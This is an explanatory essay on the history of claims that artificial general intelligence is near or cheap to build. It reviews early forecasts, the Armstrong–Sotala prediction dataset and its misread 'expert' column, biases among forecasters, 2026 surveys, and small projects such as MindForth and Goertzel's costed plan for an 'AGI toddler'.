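# Claims that artificial general intelligence is near or cheap to build: their history, the incentives behind them, and how researchers test them

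## What kinds of claim are meant, and who has made them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. Since the 1950s, people have announced that such a system is a few years away, or that they have a design for one and lack only the money to build it. In *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine and that his team needed proper funding to follow it. More recently, Prothean Systems, a small company seeking investors, announced online that it had already surpassed AGI, a claim the blogger aphyr rebutted in *notes on prothean ai*.

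### The name and the community

People wanted to build general intelligence before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. When John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he meant machines that think, learn and reason as humans do, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). Several projects pursued that aim. An early program, the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into subgoals until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, but it did not learn. Cyc, which began in the mid-1980s, aimed to write down all of common sense in formal logic, with trained staff typing it in. Neither came close to general intelligence, and Pennachin and Goertzel describe both in their survey of past attempts in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

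The computer scientist Pei Wang recounts in an online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), that mainstream AI researchers moved towards particular problems and special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Pennachin and Goertzel call the result "narrow AI": programs that do only one thing, such as play chess, diagnose disease or prove theorems. Many of these programs work very well, but *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* argues that their intelligence belongs to the programmer, who has worked out in advance how to approach the problem, so the program cannot adapt when the problem changes.

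By the early 2000s, researchers who still wanted to reach the original goal needed a name for it. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title he knew would cause a quarrel. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The rival term "strong AI" was less suitable because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) quotes Gubrud's description of systems that "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and could stand in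 for human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Peter Voss, another founder of the field, also used the name early. In *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, he invited potential partners, employees and investors to hear about his company's model and business plans.

Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) came out at the end of 2006. In the preface, they named the field and distinguished it from ordinary AI research as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". So the field described its goal as near from the start. In the opening chapter, the editors complain that people treated AGI work like building perpetual motion machines, and reply that physics forbids perpetual motion but, as far as anyone knows, does not forbid AGI. The reply is sound, but it shows only that AGI is possible, not that it is near or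 cheap to build.

Researchers, hobbyists and founders of small companies formed a community around the name "artificial general intelligence". They talked on a mailing list, which Goertzel remembers starting in 2004, although its archive holds a message he sent in November 2002. About forty researchers came to a workshop in 2006. The first conference in the annual series, AGI-08, met in Memphis in March 2008, drew more than 130 people and accepted 49 of the 66 papers submitted. In the call for papers, which Goertzel sent to the list, the organisers above all sought projects with a coherent theory of intelligence, an engineering plan and some concrete results, but they also welcomed earlier-stage work and invited non-academics to attend. The programme committee included people from IBM Research, Los Alamos National Laboratory and many universities.

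The community included academics and professional researchers. Seth Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at the 2009 conference, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the results. Eleven of the 21 were in academia, including six doctoral students. Eight more led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. Their median date for an even chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, by holding a text conversation as a human would, was 2040, so they did not all expect AGI within a few years. The sample is tiny, and people who travel to an AGI conference are probably more hopeful than most.

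*Above-Average AI Scientists* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a less friendly account. Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of AGI and had hopes of his own in the field, judged the typical conference attendee to be an above-average scientist, but well short of the leading names in mainstream AI. At one early conference, he had lunch with the head of a funded corporate AGI project and discovered that the man rejected evolution. It struck him that nobody had to pass any test before starting an AGI project. He attributed the make-up of the field to a selection effect, in which people able to see how hard AGI was chose other work. His account is an impression of his rivals, unsupported by measurements, but he was right that anyone could enter the field. This helps explain why careful research programmes and hopeless ones were both called AGI.

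### What would count as AGI

The short definition at the head of this section leaves out much disagreement. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes how the definition has narrowed. At first an AGI had to do any task a human could, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics lagged behind, most of the field settled for tasks that a person could do at a computer, and later for most of the "economically valuable" ones. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which Tech Policy Press' *the myth of agi* describes, the test was whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit.

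The word "general" caused as much trouble within the AGI community. Wang distinguishes between systems that can solve every problem humans can solve, systems that can solve every problem a computer can solve in principle, and systems that can at least try any problem they are given. He and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a machine with the potential to solve any problem, given the right experience, not one that already solves everything.

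Whether a claim is true can depend on which definition of AGI is used. The first goal of Goertzel's 2010 plan was an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general abilities of a small child, which would then learn more. Such a system would be a major success if judged by its potential, but it would not meet OpenAI's standard, because toddlers do very little economically valuable work. Conversely, a product could earn $100 billion and still be quite narrow. Anyone who announces AGI without saying which definition they are using can declare success early or put off admitting failure indefinitely.

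### A date, a price, a design, an achievement

Claims that AGI is near or cheap come in four kinds, and different evidence bears on each.

Some people predict that AGI will arrive by a certain date, such as "within five years". Until that date, there is only indirect evidence for judging the prediction, such as how the same person's earlier predictions turned out and whether the intermediate steps are happening on schedule. Many predictions also come with a condition. Nobody can show that "AGI in ten years if we are funded" is wrong unless the funding arrives.

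Other claims include a price, such as "for a few million dollars". It is easy to calculate what thirty programmers cost for five years, but harder to judge whether they could build AGI in that time, because that depends on the design. Goertzel's 2010 post offered a design, a price and a date, and the price and date could be no more reliable than the design.

A design claim, "I know how it works", is the most difficult to judge from outside. According to Wang, an AGI project consists of a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model that puts the theory into symbols or mathematics, and a program that runs. A claimant may have only the theory, or may have the theory and the model but no hope of producing the program. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, is the clearest example of the second case. It treats intelligence as getting the highest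 possible score on some measure while interacting with an environment, and it specifies exactly what an ideal agent would do, but no computer can run it. Hutter also described a limited version, AIXItl, which considers every program up to a chosen length, works out which promises the best score, and runs that one. Goertzel (2002) explained to the mailing list that this method is provably about as good as any program of that length, but only up to a constant factor, which includes the work of trying all the others. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so every extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. Goertzel thought the work highly significant as theory but of little use for building anything.

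The last kind is the achievement claim, which says that artificial general intelligence has already been built. In principle this is the easiest to test, because other people can choose tasks and run the system on them without judging the theory or the money involved. The usual mistake is to treat one success as proof of a general ability. Wang warns that when someone says a system has a capability, the evidence is often a single instance of it. The General Problem Solver, despite its name, was a program that solved puzzles.

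### Unfunded and pseudo-theoretical claims

An unfunded claim says that a person or group could build AGI soon, although they lack the money, staff or computing power to show it. Such claims often come with a request for funds. A pseudo-theoretical claim rests on a theory of intelligence that uses technical language but yields no working mechanism and no testable prediction. Both terms describe claims rather than people, since the same researcher can publish a sound theorem and also an untestable model of the mind.

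Either fault can occur without the other. A rich company can publish an empty theory, and people with very little money can have a real mechanism. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that notable entries in the ARC Prize Foundation's competition included methods that used very small neural networks with no prior training and achieved competitive scores on reasoning puzzles. Their makers could show a program and a score rather than only a plan.

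Neither fault proves a claim false. A lack of money is not evidence against an idea. An empty theory removes one reason to believe that a system will work, but the system might still work for reasons its inventor has misunderstood. AGI might also arrive on the date somebody predicted, by a route that person never considered. Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledged this possibility in their own case, writing that AGI might exist within ten years thanks to methods unrelated to any in their book.

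### Language models, scaling and tests

The methods that came to dominate were not the ones the book had favoured. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue text. At each point in the training text, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may number many billions, to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. To write an answer, the model picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With further training in following instructions and using tools, LLMs became the basis of today's chatbots and of agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

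Scaling means improving such systems by using more computing power, more data and larger models. Over the range researchers have explored, each tenfold increase in computing power has reduced the error in predicting text by a fairly steady proportion. A developer can therefore train some small models, plot the curve and estimate the gain from a large one before paying for it, whereas investors had no such curve for the early AGI designs. It is harder to predict which new abilities will come with the gain.

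Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI, which François Chollet released in 2019, consists of visual puzzles. The system sees a few examples of coloured squares changing on a grid and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. As in a school exam, a system that has already seen the questions can do well without understanding the subject. To prevent this, researchers use a held-out test set, made up of tasks that developers never see and so can't fit a system to in advance. Without one, even an honest score is hard to interpret. When OpenAI's model o3 answered more than a quarter of the questions in a very difficult mathematics benchmark, Science News pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its data while developing the model.

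ARC-AGI also gives a rough idea of how fast AI has improved. Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on the benchmark's second version. The best of the 1,455 teams in that year's public competition reached 24% on the private tasks, at $0.20 per task according to ARC Prize (2025). By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Competitors and companies work under different conditions, so their scores are not strictly comparable, and the computer scientist Ben Recht has objected that the puzzles are too odd and specific to measure anything general. But AI has improved on other tasks too. In early 2025 Science News reported that the most advanced agents struggled to order a pizza online; by late 2026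 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Researchers disagree about whether this already amounts to AGI, partly because they define it differently. It is not absurd to say in December 2026 that AGI is near, but the progress of LLMs is no evidence for an unrelated design that its inventor has yet to build.

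## How accurate were earlier predictions of human-level AI?

The first people to predict machines with general intelligence worked at places such as Harvard, Dartmouth, IBM and Bell Telephone Laboratories. They had computers when few people did, and governments soon paid for much of their research. Their forecasts show that able, well-funded people can be very wrong about dates. Most of them wrote about "intelligent" machines. Later writers used the term "human-level AI", which means roughly what AGI means now.

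### What the founders predicted

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (August 1955) proposed a two-month workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College. The group would study how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer. They did not promise a thinking machine by the end of the workshop, but researchers worked on all four problems for decades afterwards.

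The four also thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the computers of the day, rather than the computers themselves. Marvin Minsky still held a version of this view in 1961, when he told a panel that an IBM 704 with more memory might just possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of the early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, notes that a 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. The best LLMs need far more computing power than such a phone has.

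Herbert Simon, who helped to write the General Problem Solver, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon made his most famous forecast in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book.

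Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because the surrounding passage is about which jobs people would keep. Simon expected machines to take over the tasks in which their advantage over people was greatest and to leave people the rest, such as work in rough surroundings, some services and some kinds of open-ended problem solving. But the passage qualifies the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests, because Simon limited only what it would be economical to have machines do, not what they would be able to do. As a statement about technology, the forecast was wrong, since machines in 1980 were still far from being able to do "any work".

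In 1959 I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former codebreaker, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about thirteen to thirty years. He supposed that a machine good enough to design a better one might cost $100 million. In 1962 he predicted that such machines would set off an explosion of progress in 1978, and put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central date was now sixteen years later than the one he had given in 1962. Good did give margins of error, but the latest year within any of them was 2004.

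Minsky's own published forecasts were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He is better remembered for a forecast in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (Darrach, 1970). The article quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, and that it would reach the level of a genius a few months later. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this a little optimistic and estimated fifteen years.

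Minsky denied saying what Darrach quoted in *Life*. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Darrach was careless. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach interviewed, complained that Darrach had described things he never saw. But the only direct evidence that Darrach invented the quotation is Minsky's word. Minsky later recalled that in 1970 he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of his saying so is from 1981. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence of what Minsky believed,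 but the sentence he wrote himself in 1967 shows that he was optimistic.

### How common was the optimism?

Predictions by a few famous people do not show what most researchers believed. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI, tracked down original sources, and concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that even then it was less widespread than the quotations suggest. Most early publications gave no date for human-level AI. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it than those who expected a revolution.

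Some of the doubters were eminent. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At the 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, was unmoved and asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading it he came to think that Dreyfus had been largely right, for roughly the right reasons. He acknowledges that he had the benefit of hindsight.

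By the mid-1970s most researchers had become cautious. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years, a range too wide to be a useful prediction. When money and excitement returned in the early 1980s, they went mainly to expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow job. One of them configured orders for new computers and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers who remembered the 1960s warned their younger colleagues against overclaiming, and at a panel in 1984 they introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. A later search of the literature found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, so the old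 joke that AI researchers have said "twenty years" every year since Dartmouth is wrong about that period.

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. Michie (1973) reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Asked when a computing system would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% chose twenty years or less, 32% chose between twenty and fifty years, and 42% chose more than fifty. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, wrote that such forecasts lacked an objective basis and that he could only record samples of opinion.

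Michie's poll suggests that predictions in this period were less optimistic overall than the famous ones. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that its median answer, fifty years, was longer than the median in almost every survey since, which was usually thirty to forty years. She counts 63 respondents, against eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of forecasts, so if the two disagree, the famous optimists are the outliers. But the poll has weaknesses. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who thought thirty-five years might have rounded up to fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie explained little about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The poll also came sixteen years after Dartmouth, so disappointment may have made respondents less optimistic.

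The 1972 respondents who chose twenty years or less had been proved wrong by 1992. The fifty-year answer pointed to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which few people would have called the equal of an adult human. Whether such a system exists in December 2026 depends on the definition. Either way, the majority of the 1972 respondents came much closer than Simon or Good.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

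Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to use a systematic collection of predictions instead of the famous quotations. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

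Few predictions were as explicit as "a 50% chance by 2040", so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year by hand. Where someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. Where someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median. If someone had given a date only for a less or more advanced machine, such as a childlike AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. Under the midpoint rule, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* observes, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can produce dates fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

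Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions of AGI, regardless of the track record. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get that feedback the next day, but people who predict AGI may never get it. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, which is steady work whose pace managers can estimate from experience, from insight, which is an idea nobody has had yet. Many predictors assumed AGI would arrive when computers reached the speed of a human brain. This treats the problem as pure grind, and they often failed to explain why no new idea would be necessary. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, as an example of a problem that requires insight. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem,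 because they know how hard insight is to foresee.

The collected dates disagreed so much that many had to be wrong. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead, which made up about a third of the predictions. That range is convenient for predictors, because a machine twenty years away makes their work important today, and they may well have retired by the time anyone can check.

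Armstrong and Sotala also looked separately at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and found much the same pattern of waiting times as in the rest. They took this as a sign that newer predictors were repeating the old mistakes. But nobody who predicted AGI in a hundred years could have been proved wrong by 2012, so the failed predictions were bound to be short-range, which weakens the comparison. In *AI timeline predictions*, a post on the same data, Armstrong noted another distortion, which is that many early sceptics declared AI impossible and so gave no date to plot.

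A better test of whether people were learning is whether later predictors expected a shorter wait, as they should have if they were closing in on a real date. In AI Impacts' version of the data, they expected a slightly longer one, but the correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait was only 0.13, which is close to zero. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, however, so a strong trend would have been surprising. The only predictions that stand out are the six from before 1980, which all gave a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. That would happen by chance about one time in 64.

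AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, cut the collection from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that weren't about general intelligence. It also added a few predictions that the original search had missed. The median predicted date on Armstrong's measure stayed at 2030.

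Cleaning the data could not fix the sample's narrow range of sources. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by author and found that three groups supplied about 70% of them. Five came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who had met on a few mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The institute that paid for the search had grown out of the same circle of futurists. Machine learning specialists might have found a rather different set of predictions if they had done the search.

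### An error in a spreadsheet

The paper's best-known result, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was based on a mistake. The result would have implied that years of work on AI taught people nothing about when AGI would come. Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained the mistake in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

The published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It did have eight columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model, by a philosophical argument, or by restating someone else's view. One of the eight was labeled "expert authority". A mark in it seems to have meant that an expert had offered an opinion without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. At some point Armstrong and Sotala read this column as a list of the experts. The paper compares 62 experts with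 33 non-experts, which are exactly the numbers of predictions marked and unmarked in that column.

As a result, AI researchers who had given an argument for their date could be counted as non-experts, as Goertzel and Hutter were, and outsiders who had given none could be counted as experts, as the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach was. Five people, including I. J. Good, appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on one occasion and not on another. Entries of this kind made up a little over a tenth of the data, and the overlap would tend to make the two groups look alike.

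The mistake removed the evidence for the claim but left the question open, and Grace did not claim the opposite. Only about ten of the 95 entries seemed obviously misplaced to her, though she had other doubts about thirty more, and she did not have time to reclassify everyone. Armstrong instead broke the predictions down by each person's field.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
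|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. People who worked on AGI were the most likely to put it 10 to 25 years off, and people outside all three fields were the most likely to put it beyond their grandchildren's working lives. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The dataset holds only 13 predictions by AGI researchers, so 54% is seven predictions and 8% is one. The figures for "others" fit a group of eight, in which 13% is also a single prediction, and one more like it would have doubled the share. The clustering is better supported than the differences between groups, because every group except "others" still chose 10 to 25 years more often than other distances.

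### Who predicts, and whose predictions get into print

The differences between groups could mean that some people know more or are more hopeful. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains the second possibility. A person's prediction of when AGI will come depends partly on knowledge and partly on temperament. People who think it is near are more likely to go into AI, and within AI they are more likely to work on AGI. Even if everyone then learned the same facts, people in the field would on average predict earlier dates than equally well-informed people outside it.

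AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that predictions made since 2000 had median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for others. AI Impacts used such gaps to estimate that the bias was at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and at most several decades more between AI researchers and the rest. The bias may be smaller because expertise might explain part of each gap, and people who stay away from a field may be too pessimistic about it.

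Differences in temperament between groups matter more because the groups don't make predictions in proportion to their size. AGI researchers, a tiny profession, made 13 of the 41 predictions since 2000, while people outside AI and futurism made six. Surveys were similarly skewed, with four in five of those AI Impacts had recorded aimed at AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* concludes that an overall median date depends heavily on who is in the sample.

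AI Impacts could only compare the groups' predictions with one another, not measure their error, because human-level AI had not arrived. The AGI researchers' median prediction of 2033 seems less odd in 2026 than it did in 2015, but this is because of LLMs rather than the researchers' own designs.

A second bias comes from what people choose to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are published more often than late ones. People tend to state views that they expect others to find surprising. Someone who thinks AGI is ten years off also has more reason to write a book about it than someone who thinks it is a century off, and a publisher has more reason to print it. People who compile predictions can add further bias. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass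 the Turing test by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

This should affect surveys less, since respondents only have to answer a question. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. The median answer in the survey of the 2009 AGI conference was 2040, seven years later than in AGI researchers' public statements. In the Kruel interviews, AI researchers gave dates eleven years later than in AI researchers' public statements, but AGI researchers gave dates two years earlier than in their group's statements. AI Impacts put the effect at less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate", and Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison, which makes the estimate less reliable.

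Another theory is that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to enjoy it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed this in 2007 and named it the Maes-Garreau law. Pattie Maes of MIT had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each date fell at about the time the predictor would turn seventy. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

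Most predictions of human-level AI don't fit the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people expect a technology to arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala estimated life expectancies for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports the correlation between predictors' ages and how long they expected to wait for AGI. It would be strongly negative if the law held, because older people would expect a shorter wait, but it was −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts suggests that the law might still hold for technologies more likely than human-level AI to save the predictor from death directly, such as copying a mind. So this kind of wishful thinking is not a large part of the problem, although hope can bias forecasts in other ways.

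AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) judged forecasts of AGI to be less reliable than many other kinds of prediction, but possibly still "fairly informative" when taken together. That seems about right, as long as the middle of a skewed sample isn't treated as the best available estimate.

### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters can now draw on their knowledge of LLMs, and some researchers choose respondents and word questions more carefully. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events over shorter periods, in April and May. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster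 said 2047.

These dates assume that the milestone will come before 2100. Forecasters who see a fair chance that it won't must leave that chance out of their answers, so their dates are earlier than they would be without the assumption. The dates, 2047 and 2050, are also 21 and 24 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. The panel's members answered a precise question that somebody else had chosen, which removes much of the publication bias, so the match does not show that they are repeating an old habit. But it is no extra reason to believe them either.

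Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published much more hopeful figures in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). In surveys conducted in August, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff may know of research that the public has not seen, but they have also chosen to work at a company whose purpose depends on AI becoming very powerful. The survey alone cannot separate inside knowledge from a hopeful temperament, which is the same problem AI Impacts had with the AGI researchers.

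The 2030 and 2050 forecasts do not contradict each other. A system could make one great discovery in chemistry and still be a worse lawyer, editor or accountant than the best people in those jobs. The panel's milestone requires it to beat nearly all of them in every such occupation. The 2030 date has an advantage over most of the older predictions because it will arrive while most of the people who named it are still working.

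## Why did small projects say that only money was missing?

Between the 1990s and 2017, Arthur T. Murray, Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky all said that their AGI projects needed money to go further. They differed widely in their training and in how much work they had to show, and there is no sign that any of them was trying to cheat anyone. They published their plans and arguments, so readers can see what each lacked besides money.

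### A mind written in Forth

Murray, an independent scholar in Seattle, called himself Mentifex, a made-up Latin word for "mindmaker". The *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots* (Mentifex) says that he began writing an artificial mind in July 1993 on a Commodore Amiga, a home computer. He announced its first thought in late 1994 on Usenet, the public discussion system of the time, in newsgroups for many programming languages. Only the users of Forth, a compact language popular for controlling robots and telescopes, took much interest. An engineer who built robots as a hobby visited to give him a lesson, and Murray spent 1998 rewriting the program in Forth. *Mindlink Brain to Robot*, an early appeal from his project to other robot builders, described the goal as a "stupid but first-of-its-kind" automaton.

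MindForth accepted typed English sentences made up of a subject, a verb and an object, and stored the words as linked concepts. To produce a sentence, it activated one concept and let the activation spread along the links, while a simple grammar determined which part of speech came next. Suppose a user had typed "cats eat fish" and "boys eat bread". After "cats eat", the program had to choose "fish", although "bread" was also linked to "eat". Murray solved this by adding activation left over from the subject to activation from the verb, so that the right object had the highest activation. He called this "slosh-over" and got it working on 7 June 2006. Users could question the program about what they had told it, but it gradually lost old entries that it had not reactivated, and it lost everything they had typed when they switched it off.

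The program was real and did something, and Murray gave it away. He was also candid about the project's weaknesses. The manual describes the program as "not yet very powerful". In July 2003, when a Usenet user quoted his website in a thread called *Artificial intelligence (AI) has been solved* (Aozotorp, 2003), Murray joined in with a list of points for and against his own textbook. The points against it included that better and more authoritative AI textbooks existed, and that people on the internet considered his project odd.

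Murray's headline claims are hard to reconcile. The website said in 2003 that AI had been solved, but the manual says that the program became a genuine AI in June 2006 and "True AI" on 22 January 2008. The later dates mark improvements to a small program, each of which he took for the decisive one.

The most detailed objection came in September 2003, in the replies to Murray's *Standards in Artificial Intelligence*, a notice he had posted to a newsgroup for C++ programmers. David B. Held wrote that a good theory explains what people observe and predicts something that isn't trivial, and that Murray's theory did neither. In that theory, each concept in a mind corresponds to a nerve fibre or a bundle of them. Held complained that Murray had named the parts of a mind without describing any in enough detail for a programmer to build. He contrasted the theory with ACT-R, a research programme at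 Carnegie Mellon University that consists of many models, each meant to explain how people solve one particular problem.

Held was insulting, but he said what would change his mind. Murray could predict a new fact about intelligence that experiments or observations of neurological patients later confirmed, or he could produce a program at least as intelligent as those other researchers already had. Murray offered neither. He agreed that his program was "precariously brittle" and hoped that cleverer volunteers would fix it. When Held asked how long-term memories form, Murray answered that short-term memories probably become long-term over time, which does little to explain how.

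Held argued too confidently that a brain is a collection of specialised problem solvers, and that people would have to understand each of them in detail to make anything remotely intelligent. Developers built LLMs without that understanding. But his two tests of a theory do not depend on that argument.

When asked about abstract reasoning, Murray wrote that syllogistic reasoning was the next step "IFF we obtain funding", using the logician's abbreviation for "if and only if". A syllogism is an inference such as "all men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is mortal". Programs had been drawing logical inferences since the 1950s, and adding syllogisms to MindForth would have taken a programmer's time rather than a grant. His *AI Mind FAQ* instead says that AI projects fail because their programmers lack a well-developed theory of mind, which he thought he already had.

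### Thirty-three people for five years

Goertzel had much more to show. He had trained as a mathematician and led a 45-person AGI research team at a company called Webmind between 1998 and 2001. He then continued his work at a smaller firm, Novamente, and in OpenCog, an open-source project that implemented his design, CogPrime. CogPrime had separate kinds of memory and learning methods for facts, skills, events, sensations and goals, all connected through a shared store of knowledge. Goertzel expected the methods to help one another, an effect he called "cognitive synergy".

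In October 2010 he had just finished a 900-page book about the design with several colleagues. The last chapter described how the system would respond to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks". Nobody had yet built a system that could do this, and in a blog post he worked out what it would cost to build one.

Goertzel wanted ten AI programmers, five more to make OpenCog run efficiently on many machines, five people for robotics and five for virtual worlds. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to look after the documentation brought the total to 30, and Goertzel, Pennachin and a business manager made it 33. At an average of $130,000 each a year, including overheads, they would cost $4.3 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to cover computers and an office, or $25 million over five years. The same project would cost $35 million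 in Silicon Valley, $13 million in a country such as Brazil or China, and perhaps $10 million with more local staff. He had earlier estimated $3 million a year, with an 80% chance of success within ten years.

The five years were meant to end with the "AGI toddler". A reader of the post joked that he was glad a god would take only $4.3 million and three years. Goertzel corrected him, saying that the $4.3 million was for one year and that the project would produce a toddler after three to seven years.

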